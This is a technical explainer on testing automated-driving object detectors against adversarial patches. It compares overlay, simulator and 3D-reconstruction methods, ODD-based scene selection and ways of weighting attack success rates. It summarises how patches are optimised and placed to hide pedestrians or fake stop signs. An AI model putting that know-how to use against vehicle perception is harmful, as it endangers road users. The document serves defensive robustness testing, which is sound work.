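# Testing driving perception with digitally inserted adversarial patches: how realistic test datasets are built

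## What a digitally patched test image is and why testers build them

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one area, optimised to make a vision model fail when a camera sees it. The pattern can be on a road sign, a billboard, the back of a truck or a pedestrian's jacket, and the object it is on is called its carrier. Automated vehicles rely on vision models to find pedestrians, other vehicles and signs, so testers need to know what happens when a patch comes into view. They can print patches and photograph them outdoors for a few dozen or a few hundred cases, but this is slow, and it can be dangerous with a moving car. Testers therefore often add the patch by computer to a photograph, a simulated scene or a 3D reconstruction of a real place, and give the resulting image to the vision model as if a camera had taken it.

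A tester might want to know whether an approaching car's vision model still detects a pedestrian at a crossing when the pedestrian's jacket has a patch on the chest.

### What a detector outputs

The model is usually an object detector, which locates objects in an image and assigns each one a class. For each candidate object, it outputs a box (the coordinates of two opposite corners), a score for each class it can recognise, such as person, car or stop sign, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Most detectors output far more boxes than there are objects, as Andéol, Mossina and colleagues explain in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025). Non-maximum suppression deletes near-duplicates, a threshold then removes boxes with low confidence, and the remaining boxes count as detections.

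Suppose the detector gives the pedestrian at the crossing a confidence of 0.85, and the threshold for detection is 0.4. If the patch lowers the confidence to 0.35, the box disappears from the output, and the rest of the driving software receives no pedestrian from that frame. If the patch lowers it only to 0.45, the detector still reports the pedestrian, but it would not with a threshold of 0.5. A failure count therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

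The box also has to be in the right place. Testers measure this with intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B_{\text{pred}} \cap B_{\text{true}})}{\text{area}(B_{\text{pred}} \cup B_{\text{true}})}$$

Under the usual rule, given in *VISLIX* (2025), a detection is correct if the IoU exceeds a set value, typically 0.5. An object without a correct detection is a miss, and a box that marks something else as the object is a false detection. A patch can cause either error, making the detector miss the pedestrian or report a stop sign where there is only a jacket.

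### From invisible changes to visible patches

Researchers first made vision models fail with changes that people cannot see. In the notation of Yan and Yin's survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), an attacker starts from an image $\mathbf{x}_0$ and looks for an altered image $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ with

$$\|\tilde{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}_0\|_p \le \epsilon ,$$

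where $\epsilon$ is a small budget. With $p = \infty$ this just means that no pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$. Such changes typically cover the whole image, sky and road included, and that makes them awkward to carry out on a street. Nobody can tint the sky by one brightness step in 255. The attacker would need access to the image after the camera had captured it.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced one region of the image with a pattern and put no limit on how conspicuous it could be. In their demonstration, an image classifier, a model that outputs one label for a whole picture, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker on the table, the classifier output "toaster" with 99% confidence.

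For their digital tests, Brown and colleagues defined a patch application operator, $A(p, x, l, t)$. It takes a patch $p$, an image $x$, a location $l$ and a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and returns the image with the transformed patch pasted at that location. All later forms of digital patching elaborate on this operator, and they differ mainly in how much of the scene they take into account. The original ignored the scene and put the patch at random places on 400 random photographs for each patch size. The printed sticker was weaker in one respect, since it worked on a third-party recognition app only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggested that this might be because they had not optimised it for printing.

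Their patch relied on expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Earlier adversarial images often stopped working when the viewpoint, light or camera noise changed. EOT optimises a pattern over many such random changes so that it works across them. When Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern, a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

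Brown and colleagues expected an object detector to find a toaster at the patch, with its other detections unchanged. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, instead optimised a patch to prevent detection, and showed that a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres could hide the person holding it. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, the detector found 87% of people when the patch was random noise and 26% when it was their best adversarial patch. The noise is an early example of a neutral patch, a plain or random pattern with the same size and position as the adversarial one. It separates the effect of covering part of the body, which lowered detection by 13 percentage points, from the effect of the adversarial pattern, which lowered it by about 61 more.

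Most later studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the patch produces the intended failure, though they differ on which cases they count. Thys and colleagues used the detector's output on the clean images as ground truth, so everyone in the test started out as detected, and the 26% still detected with the patch corresponds to an ASR of about 74%. They measured this with digitally pasted patches, applying the same kinds of random rotation, scaling and brightness changes they had used to make the patch. For the printed patch, they showed video footage but gave no success rate. It seemed to work quite well as long as the person held it in the right position.

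### The layers of the image

The picture of the crossing has four layers, and whoever builds a digital test has to supply each one. The background is the street: road surface, parked cars, weather and light. Which streets belong in the test depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which the British standards body BSI defines in its vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) as the operating conditions a driving system is designed for. These include limits on place, weather and time of day. A system meant for motorways in daylight may never have to deal with a pedestrian at a crossing at night.

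The road user or sign stands in front of the background. A pedestrian may already be in the original photograph, or the tester may insert one. An inserted pedestrian needs to be the right size for the distance, with feet on the ground and a believable shadow.

Folds in the jacket distort the patch, and an arm may cover a corner of it. The patch also looks smaller from farther away. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 40 centimetres wide covers 80 pixels at 5 metres but only 16 at 25 metres, too few to show fine detail. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports the effect of distance for printed patches. The detector's average precision, a summary score for accuracy, recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to nine metres.

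When a camera photographs a patch on a street, blur, exposure and sensor noise affect both the patch and its surroundings. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, describe four stages between the street and the model: the real object, capture, preprocessing and recognition. A printed patch goes through all four, but a patch pasted onto a finished photograph is added after capture. It therefore has no shadows on it, no objects such as lamp posts in front of it and no sensor noise unless the tester simulates them.

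### Four ways to obtain a patched image

| Method | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph a printed patch | High for every new image | Low; light, weather and traffic are those of the day | Highest; ink, cloth, light and lens are real |
| Overlay a patch on a photograph | Lowest | Free choice of patch and position, but one viewpoint and one light per photograph | Real street, imitated patch |
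| Render a patch in a simulator | High to build varied scenes, low per image afterwards | Highest; weather, cameras and road users are all adjustable | Patch and street match each other, but neither is real |
| Attach a patch inside a 3D reconstruction | Capture and computation for every place, low per image afterwards | New viewpoints, mostly near those of the original capture | Real place, with errors where the reconstruction is poor |

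Tests with printed patches yield few images for each combination of conditions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* physically tested 30 patches at five light levels, three distances and angles from −90° to 90°, using 540 frames taken with a phone. That is 18 frames per patch, and light and distance alone make 15 combinations, even at a single angle. APRICOT, a public collection of photographed printed patches, has roughly a thousand images, and nobody can swap a new patch into a scene that has already been photographed.

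An image-plane overlay, a patch warped and pasted onto a finished image, removes that limit. Testers can try a hundred patches on one photograph of the crossing in an afternoon. But the overlay has no 3D model of the jacket, so whoever writes the pasting code has to reproduce the folds, the covered corner and the evening light.

In a simulator, the patch becomes part of the scene before the virtual camera captures it. Liu and colleagues worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They first put a plain green patch into the scene and then streamed the adversarial pattern onto it, so that CARLA rendered it with the same shading as everything else. Their tool builds a scene from a configuration file and labels every object automatically. A tester can lower the sun and rerun the crossing with nothing else changed, which is impossible on a real street. However, the whole scene is computer-generated,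 and a detector may behave differently on such images than on camera images, with or without a patch.

The newest method starts from recordings of a real street. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds driving scenes from camera images and laser scans with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that a computer can render from new viewpoints. The researchers added 14 animated pedestrians in patched clothing, who walk along paths drawn by hand. For each pixel, the software shows whichever is nearer, the pedestrian or the street scene, so a parked car can hide a pedestrian's legs. It also adjusts the pedestrian's brightness and colour to the light of the scene. This is close to the crossing example, but the effort has shifted to preparing the scenes. The researchers reconstructed 88 scenes from one dataset alone and checked the paths in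 each by hand.

Wang and colleagues also tested older patches in their scenes. Against one common detector, the method of Thys and colleagues reached an attack success rate of about 41% in scenes from the Waymo dataset and 15% in scenes from nuScenes, another collection of driving recordings. Both are well below the 74% reported in the original overlay test. The two tests used different detectors and images, so the more realistic scenes cannot explain the whole drop, but a gap this large raises the question of what the overlay test measured.

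### Why overlays alone became suspect

Geometry is part of the problem. If the pedestrian turns 60° away from the camera, a flat patch on the jacket appears half as wide, and at 80° only about a sixth as wide. An overlay that keeps the patch facing the camera shows the detector a pattern that no camera could have recorded from that angle. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues found in *REAP* (2022) that simple synthetic tests overestimated the attack success rate of patches on road signs. In *AdvScene* (2026), Yuan and Zhang recorded a success rate of 0.19% for printed patches in close, steeply angled views where overlays had predicted about 60%.

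Printing a patch also weakens it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, while the same patches, when printed, lowered it only to 0.90. These averages do not measure how many objects were missed, and an object at 0.66 would still clear a threshold of 0.4. The study attributes much of the weakening to colour because 99% of pixels differed between the digital patch and its print, although that figure does not measure how large the differences were.

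Digital overlays can change the ranking of patches as well as overstate their effect on the detector, so testers can't correct the results just by applying a discount. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compared patches on a vehicle with patches around or beside it, as seen from the air. The patch around the vehicle was the strongest in the digital test, but a different placement was the most effective in the physical test. A team that used the digital ranking to choose its worst case for printing would have printed the wrong patch. Overlays still let testers check whether a detector reacts to a pattern at all without printing anything, particularly when they compare the pattern with a neutral patch.

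### From a missed box to a driving failure

Testers ultimately want to know when a failure on a digitally patched image predicts a failure on the road. This depends partly on whether digital and printed patches produce similar results. It also depends on the car's software, which combines many frames and often several sensors, so one missed detection may not change how the car drives.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested this second half in CARLA, with a driving system in control of the car. They put a patch on a pedestrian's T-shirt that was meant to be detected as a stop sign. It biased the vision model towards stop signs, but the car never stopped for it in ten runs. (If the runs are independent, zero stops is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.) The car stopped when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian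 until the patch was as big as a real stop sign. Two normal-sized pedestrians, each wearing half of the pattern, made the car stop in up to half of the runs when they walked along with it, but never when they stood still. So the size of the patch and the time it stayed in view determined whether the vision model's error made the car stop. These results only cover false stop signs, though. A car that ignores a false stop sign for a few frames may still react too late to a pedestrian it fails to detect for just as long.

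## Choosing scenes from the operational design domain

A detector that finds a patched pedestrian at noon may miss the same pedestrian at dusk, and a test set made only of noon photographs would not show this failure. Testers therefore choose scenes based on the operational design domain. They list its conditions, divide each into ranges, rule out combinations that cannot occur, and find or render images for the rest. How they average results over those scenes can double the reported attack success rate, even with the same patch and detector.

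### What an ODD description contains

Testers can take their vocabulary from ISO 34503, the international standard for describing an ODD (ISO, 2023). It applies mainly to level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and to level 4 systems, which need no such help inside their ODD.

ISO sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery elements are fixed features such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are everything that moves, including the car itself.

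Each heading branches into finer attributes. Under ISO's rules, a developer who lists rainfall without further detail has included every kind of rain. If the system can only handle light rain, the description has to give the limit, which is 2.5 millimetres an hour in ISO's example. Limits can also depend on each other. In another ISO example, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain, so a scene at 60 km/h is inside the ODD only in dry weather.

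*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy" because the taxonomy describes road environments in general, whereas an ODD belongs to one vehicle system and changes whenever its sensors or design change. A scene list that fitted last year's car may therefore no longer fit once the manufacturer has changed the cameras. Two newer documents help with describing an ODD. ASAM's *OpenODD* (2025) specifies data formats for exchanging ODD descriptions between tools, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) gives guidance on applying ISO 34503.

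An adversarial patch does not fit naturally under any of the three headings, though ISO lets users add attributes of their own. A manufacturer probably could not usefully exclude patched objects from the ODD, because ISO requires attributes that allow the system to determine whether it is still inside its ODD, and a car whose detector has just missed a patched pedestrian has no obvious way to do so. In a patch test, the tester therefore adds the patch and its carrier to the ODD as extra attributes.

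The attributes then need numeric ranges. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, set these for a car that parks itself and brakes for pedestrians. They started from the hazard of failing to detect an object, traced the events that could lead to it, and noted the conditions behind each event, such as fog, sun angle, headlights and speed. In the ranges they then set, light rain ends at 2.5 mm an hour, moderate rain ends at 7.7 mm an hour, and low speed is below 31 km/h.

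Their classes of natural light run from sunlight, above about 108 lux, through twilight to an overcast night. A city street under lamps commonly gets about 5 to 20 lux, which would put it in the "twilight" or "very dark day" class. Neither class suits a patch test on such a street, because lamps and headlights illuminate a jacket from different directions and with different colours than the evening sky does. A tester would do better to make the lamp-lit night a separate class.

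### An example: emergency braking in a city

Suppose the emergency braking belongs to a level 4 taxi that drives at up to 50 km/h on city streets, by day and by night, in dry weather or light rain. A first, rather coarse description might look like this:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Road layout | Crossing; junction; street between junctions |
| Light | Daylight; twilight; night with street lamps |
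| Weather | Dry; light rain |
| Road surface | Dry; wet |
| Speed of the taxi | Up to 30 km/h; 31 to 50 km/h |
| Road user in its path | Pedestrian; cyclist; stopped van |
| Position of the patch | Chest; back; rear doors of the van; poster at the kerb |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 864 combinations, or cells. Removing the cells that pair rain with a dry road leaves 648. Removing those that pair a pedestrian or cyclist with a rear door, or a van with a chest, leaves 432.

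The cell for a crossing pedestrian with a chest patch has to stay because, although someone crossing at a right angle to the road is side-on to the camera and the patch is invisible, the same pedestrian may turn to look at the taxi or wait at the kerb facing it. The pedestrian's angle to the camera should therefore vary within the cell. Signs are not on the list of carriers because this function reacts to road users, but a patched stop sign would matter a great deal to a function that responds to signs. The kerbside poster stays because it could cause two kinds of error. The detector might report a pedestrian where there is only a poster, making the taxi brake unnecessarily, or the pattern might disturb the detection of a real person standing in front of it.

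In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of pruning into a procedure and applied it to aircraft collision avoidance. They group related attributes, work out which ones depend on each other, and state constraints before dividing the remaining space into ranges. They remove a combination only if it is provably impossible or harmless. For collision avoidance, the constraints reduced the number of cells from 192,000 to 76,416.

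The larger reduction came earlier, when Stefani and colleagues went from about 55 million cells to 192,000 by fixing two variables at a single value each: the previous advice to the pilot and the vertical speed of the other aircraft. This step rested on a judgement about what the test was for, whereas the constraints follow from the physics of the encounter. A patch test does the same when it leaves out the colour of the jacket or the height of the camera, as the table above does. I expect this step to leave gaps more easily than the constraints do, since nobody lists the missing cells afterwards.

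The taxi's speed also determines how large a patch looks at the moment that counts. The distance needed to stop is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the taxi needs about 21 metres at 50 km/h and 9 metres at 30 km/h. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 40-centimetre patch on a jacket is 19 pixels wide at 21 metres and 44 at 9 metres. A two-metre patch on the van's doors is still about 97 pixels wide at 21 metres. Clothing patches therefore look like a threat mainly at low speed, while the van's doors offer enough room at either speed. This is only an argument about size, and a small patch is not provably harmless, so the fast cells with clothing patches stay on the list too.

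### Covering every cell, or every pair

The simplest target is complete coverage. Stefani and colleagues define it as the share of required cells that contain at least one test case:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{required cells with at least one test case}}{\text{all required cells}}$$

Testing is complete when the ratio reaches 1. Until then, the method lists the empty cells. Even a large dataset can leave most of the required cells empty. The collision-avoidance data had 1.97 million rows but filled only 2,001 of the 76,416 required cells, or 2.6%, because nobody had recorded the data with coverage in mind.

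For the taxi, 30 scenes per cell would mean 12,960 scenes, or 38,880 images if each scene is shown with the adversarial patch, with a neutral patch and with no patch. A simulator can produce that many, but a team working from street photographs probably can't. Such a team can use combinatorial testing, which requires every pair of values to appear in at least one scene instead of filling every cell. A pair might be night with a wet road, or a cyclist with a patch on the back. With impossible combinations removed, 24 well-chosen scenes are enough to cover all pairs in the taxi example, and 72 are enough for all triples.

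*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives the usual justification for combinatorial testing, which is that testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of failures in studies of real software. *ComOpT* (2021) combined this approach with feasibility constraints and found faults in Apollo, an open driving system, in situations where the simulated car hit crossing pedestrians.

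However, the 90% figure comes from ordinary software, where a fault often sits in one branch of the code and appears whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs. A neural network has no such branches, and it may detect a patched cyclist in one photograph of a wet street at night but miss the same cyclist in the next. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites this brittleness as a reason why sampled scenes are a weak argument for sufficient ODD coverage, though it also describes combinatorial testing as a way to keep the number of tests feasible. With 24 scenes, most cells have no image and the others have one, which can only give a failure rate of 0% or 100%. Such a set can help identify which conditions to test further, but it can't give a reliable rate for any cell, and its overall rate depends on which scenes the algorithm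 picked.

### Matching how often conditions occur

Even with plenty of images in every cell, the overall rate depends on the proportion of images in each. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but their test sets aren't representative because the cells don't appear in the same proportions as they do in service.

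*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) reports an experiment with a network that labels attributes of pedestrians. The developer's accuracy figure for the network was about 95.5%. Test sets that gave every combination of attributes equal weight produced clearly different figures. Matching the frequency of each individual attribute removed most of the discrepancy, and it hardly mattered whether those frequencies came from the dataset or from the researchers' estimates. Modelling the dependencies between attributes brought the figure closer still. None of the images had adversarial patches, so the experiment supports the weighting method but does not show how failure rates under attack vary between cells of the operational design domain.

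Wiesbrock's report extends the method to whole ODDs, mainly through a probabilistically extended ontology. The ontology formally describes what can occur in the ODD and with which properties, and divides the ODD into cells much like the taxi's 432 cells. The extension gives each cell a probability.

There are too many of those probabilities to fill in by hand, so the modeller supplies marginal distributions, which give the frequency of each value on its own, and states how attributes depend on each other. For example, if it rains during 10% of driving and the road is wet during 25%, treating the two as independent would put rain on a dry road in 7.5% of scenes. Adding the rule that rain makes the road wet leaves only one distribution that matches both totals: 10% rain on a wet road, 15% a wet road without rain, and 75% a dry road without rain.

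Looser dependencies need an optimisation. The modeller writes down a function $F$ that gives the typical value of one attribute for each value of another, for instance the typical temperature $F(t)$ at time of day $t$. Among all joint distributions $\hat p$ with the right marginals, an algorithm then picks the one that stays closest to that function:

$$\min_{\hat p} \sum_{t,T} \text{dist}\big(T, F(t)\big)\,\hat p(T,t)$$

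Suppose 20% of the taxi's driving is at night, 50% of all its driving is on busy streets, and the modeller states that streets are busy by day and quiet at night. The closest fit is 50% busy day, 30% quiet day and 20% quiet night. This leaves out busy streets at night, such as those outside a theatre after a show. Wiesbrock therefore includes a noise setting, which loosens the link between time of day and how busy the streets are but preserves the totals. It might give 45% busy day, 35% quiet day, 15% quiet night and 5% busy night.

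The completed model is a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities of each attribute depend on the values of the attributes that point to it. To create a test scene, the software draws a cell from the network and then draws specific values within the cell's ranges, such as 37 km/h from the range of 31 to 50. The tester then renders the scene or looks for a matching photograph.

Wiesbrock proposes dividing the cells until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. In a patch test, a cell covering distances from 5 to 25 metres would fail this criterion, because the jacket patch shrinks from 80 pixels to 16 over that range. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can refine the cells systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as is practical.

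The same model helps to decide when testing may end. Let $p_0$ be the highest acceptable failure rate and $p$ the lower rate that the developer expects. A single pass-or-fail test has a standard deviation of $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ at the expected rate and $s_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ at the limit. The number of scenes needed is then

$$n \ge \left(\frac{k_1 s + k_2 s_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are quantiles of the normal distribution. The accepted risk of rejecting a system that is as good as expected determines $k_1$, and the risk of accepting one that is only at the limit determines $k_2$. With both risks at 5%, both quantiles are about 1.64, and a limit of 10% and an expected rate of 5% require about 290 scenes. A limit of 2% and an expected rate of 1% require about 1,550. The formula assumes independent scenes, which a hundred frames of the same crossing are not.

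These numbers are for the ODD as a whole. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculated that checking a failure rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes 9,326 tests in a single cell, even with fairly lenient error risks. All 432 cells of the taxi example would take about four million. They suggest stratified sampling instead, which means testing each cell separately, running more tests where a cell is common or its results vary a lot, and combining the failure rates weighted by the service frequencies.

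The method's main weakness is its input data. Weather services know how often it rains in a city, but the taxi's operator needs to know how often the taxi encounters pedestrians in the rain, and there may be no data on that before the service starts. Wiesbrock's demonstration uses a simplified railway environment, and the method has yet to be tested in detail on a concrete AI system and compared with conventional methods.

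### When the attacker picks the night

For an adversarial patch, the right service frequencies may still be the wrong weights. Suppose the taxi's driving falls into three conditions, with these results:

| Condition | Share of driving | Attack success rate | Contribution to the weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 10% | 7 points |
| Night | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| Rain | 10% | 20% | 2 points |

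The service-weighted attack success rate is 15%, the plain mean of the three conditions is 20%, and the rate in the worst condition is 30%. A report could quote any of these as "the" attack success rate.

Which one is appropriate depends on how the patch gets into the scene. The share of encounters that end in a patch-induced failure is

$$\sum_i P(\text{condition } i)\; P(\text{patch} \mid i)\; P(\text{failure} \mid \text{patch}, i).$$

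If somebody happens to wear a shirt whose print confuses the detector, the shirt is about as likely to appear by day as by night. The middle term is then roughly constant, and the service-weighted 15% is the right estimate of how often such an encounter leads to a failure. (Strictly, the weights should be shares of encounters with pedestrians, not of driving time.)

An attacker changes the middle term by choosing when to wear the patch. Someone who has tried it, or has read that it works better in the dark, will wear it at night, when the success rate is 30%. The 70% of driving done on dry days offers no protection, because the attacker doesn't wear the patch then. The service-weighted figure is therefore only half this attacker's chance of success. The plain mean is no better founded, since it describes an attacker who picks one of the three conditions at random.

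Attackers can choose the hour, the place and the jacket, but usually not the taxi's exact speed or the traffic around it. It therefore makes sense to take the worst case over what the attacker can choose and the service-weighted average over the rest. Suppose the 30% at night is the average of 45% at low speed and 15% at high speed, each making up half of the encounters. An attacker who can choose only the night gets 30%, but one who also finds a street where the taxi always drives slowly gets 45%. A poster that hangs at a bus stop for a month is a mixed case, because its owner chooses the place but not the light or weather.

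Wiesbrock's method can produce these figures too. In one of the report's examples, a system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, yet its average still meets the requirement. To catch this, the tester holds the attribute constant, recomputes the probabilities of everything else and tests the subgroup against the full requirement. The same calculation works for night scenes. But the worst cell needs enough images of its own, because when many rates are measured on small samples, the highest is partly due to chance.

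Reweighting can correct the results from an existing test set whose mix of conditions doesn't match service. For example, a test set might have 100 images each of dry days, night and rain, with 10, 30 and 20 failures respectively, for a raw failure rate of 20%. Multiplying each failure by the ratio of its condition's share in service to its share in the test set (2.1 for dry days, 0.6 for night and 0.3 for rain) gives 45 weighted failures, or 15%. The correction only works if the test set includes images of every condition that matters in service.

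### Finding photographs for each cell

Choosing scenes this way requires knowing which cell each photograph belongs to. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) compares what urban trucks and trams need with what public driving datasets recorded. Road users are usually labelled well, because most datasets are made for detecting them. Labels for weather and light are rare and at best give a general indication.

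Some of the missing labels can be recovered if the recording includes a position and a time. Kroth and colleagues propose OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, for road layout and roadside structures, and the weather service Open-Meteo for past conditions. The map may be out of date, and the weather history comes from meteorological models, which may show rain for a street that stayed dry. Neither source covers roadworks. For the taxi, these sources would probably be good enough to sort photographs by road layout, but too coarse to separate rain of 2 mm an hour from rain of 3 mm an hour.

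The other option is to have a model classify the images. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and written instructions, on 232 ODD concepts with ten photographs each. It measured recall, the share of photographs for which the model named the right concept. Given a plain list of all the concepts, GPT-4o reached 0.40. Splitting the task between five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather, and prescribing reasoning steps for each raised recall to 0.73. Asking for the road type first and limiting later answers to match lowered it to 0.22, because an early mistake ruled out the correct label.

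Using the best instructions, the researchers then compared four models:

| Model | All concepts | Road markings | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The weather column is based on only 120 photographs, so Maverick's lead over GPT-4o is about six photographs. Most of the photographs show daytime scenes, and the test did not count false labels. On Mapillary Vistas, a street dataset with fewer and more common categories, GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 82% of its labels were right. Ünal and colleagues consider the models usable for offline work with human oversight but not as a sensor in the car. All four models are older, and current ones may well do better.

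Labelling errors lose photographs and also bias the measured attack success rates. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 photographs, 100 of them in rain, with a true success rate of 20% in rain and 10% otherwise. If a labelling model finds 72 of the rainy photographs and wrongly adds 18 dry ones, the measured rate is 18% for "rain" and 10.3% for "dry". Mixing the cells brings their measured rates closer together, so the worst cell looks better than it is. The bias is larger if the model recognises only obvious downpours, or only those in which the patch is still easy to see. Having people check the labels in the few cells with the highest rates would take little effort and help guard against this bias.

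### Scenes just outside the boundary

ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. For the taxi, whose limit is 2.5 mm of rain an hour, this could mean testing the same crossing with the same patched pedestrian at 2 mm and at 3 mm an hour. The 3 mm scene doesn't belong in the service-weighted rate or in the search for the worst cell, because the taxi shouldn't be driving in that rain. A missed pedestrian there isn't evidence that the system fails within its specification.

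It can still show how much margin the limit leaves. If the patch succeeds in 20% of cases at 2 mm and 22% at 3 mm, the exact limit matters little. If the rate jumps to 60% at 3 mm, the taxi needs to detect quickly and reliably that the rain has become heavier. Testers also need to run the same scenes without a patch, since heavier rain may hide the pedestrian on its own.

Testers can also use results like these to revise the limits of the operational design domain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance fed traces from simulated drives into a decision tree, an algorithm that learns if-then rules, and obtained new limits that combine headlights, fog, sun angle, speed and rain. The same analysis of patched scenes might show, for instance, that a speed that is safe on a wet street by day is too high at night.

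Whether a scene falls outside the ODD depends on how the ODD's limits are worded. ISO allows limits with a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. For a system with that limit, heavy rain belongs in the scene list, and an attacker needs only a few seconds of it. Still images can show whether the detector misses the pedestrian in that rain. Whether the taxi then slows down, stops or refuses to set off depends on the software that monitors the ODD, and testing that response requires a vehicle that reacts to what it perceives.

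## Fully simulated scenes, from still images to a vehicle that reacts

A driving simulator can produce still images of a pedestrian wearing a patch in the rain, and it can also run a driving system in a simulated car to test whether the car brakes. The two kinds of test often give different results. A patch may hide a stop sign in many camera frames while the car still stops in time. The effect also depends on the maneuver, since an error that makes a car stop may not be able to steer it out of its lane.

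### From an empty town to a labelled image

In CARLA, a tester picks one of several ready-made towns, sets the weather (the height of the sun, cloud, rain, puddles and fog each have a number) and adds traffic and a carrier. The patch goes onto the carrier as a texture, an image that the simulator wraps around a 3D surface. Each point on the surface has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, that identify the matching point in the texture. To draw a camera image, the simulator finds the surface point behind each pixel, looks up the texture colour $a(u,v)$ and multiplies it by the light falling on that point. For a matt surface, the simplest version is

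$$c = a(u,v)\,\big(E_{\text{sky}} + E_{\text{sun}}\max(0,\cos\theta)\big),$$

where $E_{\text{sky}}$ and $E_{\text{sun}}$ are the strengths of skylight and sunlight, and $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of the sun and the perpendicular to the surface. If a tree blocks the sun, the second term disappears and the patch darkens along with the jacket around it. CARLA's own lighting is more elaborate, but it too normally treats the patch like any other surface.

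The labels come from the same calculation, which determines which object each pixel shows and how far away it is. The simulator can save both with the image. The tester then moves the camera and repeats the process.

### CARLA-GeAR: one street with three versions of the billboard

CARLA-GeAR, which Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues first released in 2022 and describe in *CARLA-GEAR* (2024), automates these steps for patches on roadside billboards and on the back of a truck. A configuration file sets the billboard's position in the town and defines an area around it. For each image, the tool clears the street, places the camera car at a random spot in that area and adds random vehicles and pedestrians. It then saves the image, the labels and the exact positions of the camera and billboard. The truck is placed at a random location in the town, with the camera car at a random distance behind it.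 Generating a set of 50 images took about eight minutes on a desktop computer.

The tool writes labels for four vision tasks: semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel; monocular depth estimation, which uses one camera to estimate the distance at every pixel; object detection; and stereo 3D detection, which uses two cameras to place boxes in space.

For the published datasets, Nesti and colleagues used six scenes with one billboard, three with two billboards and one with the truck. Each scene has three test sets of 50 images. All three use the same seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, so the cars, pedestrians and camera positions are identical. The sets differ only in whether the billboard shows the adversarial patch, a random pattern (the neutral patch) or nothing.

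Each billboard patch measured 3.7 by 7.4 metres. At 25 metres, it would be almost 300 pixels wide for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, compared with 16 pixels for the jacket patch at the crossing. Nesti and colleagues also optimised each patch against one network at one billboard, with full access to the network. The results are probably close to a worst case for that street corner, and they are little evidence of how patches on clothing would perform.

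They used the datasets to compare three defences, Z-Mask, FPDA and HyperNeuron, which raise an alarm when they find unusually strong activity inside the network. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patched image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one. All three did well in most scenes, with Z-Mask the most consistent. But they did poorly in two of the billboard scenes and in the truck scene, so tests on only the other seven scenes would have made them look dependable.

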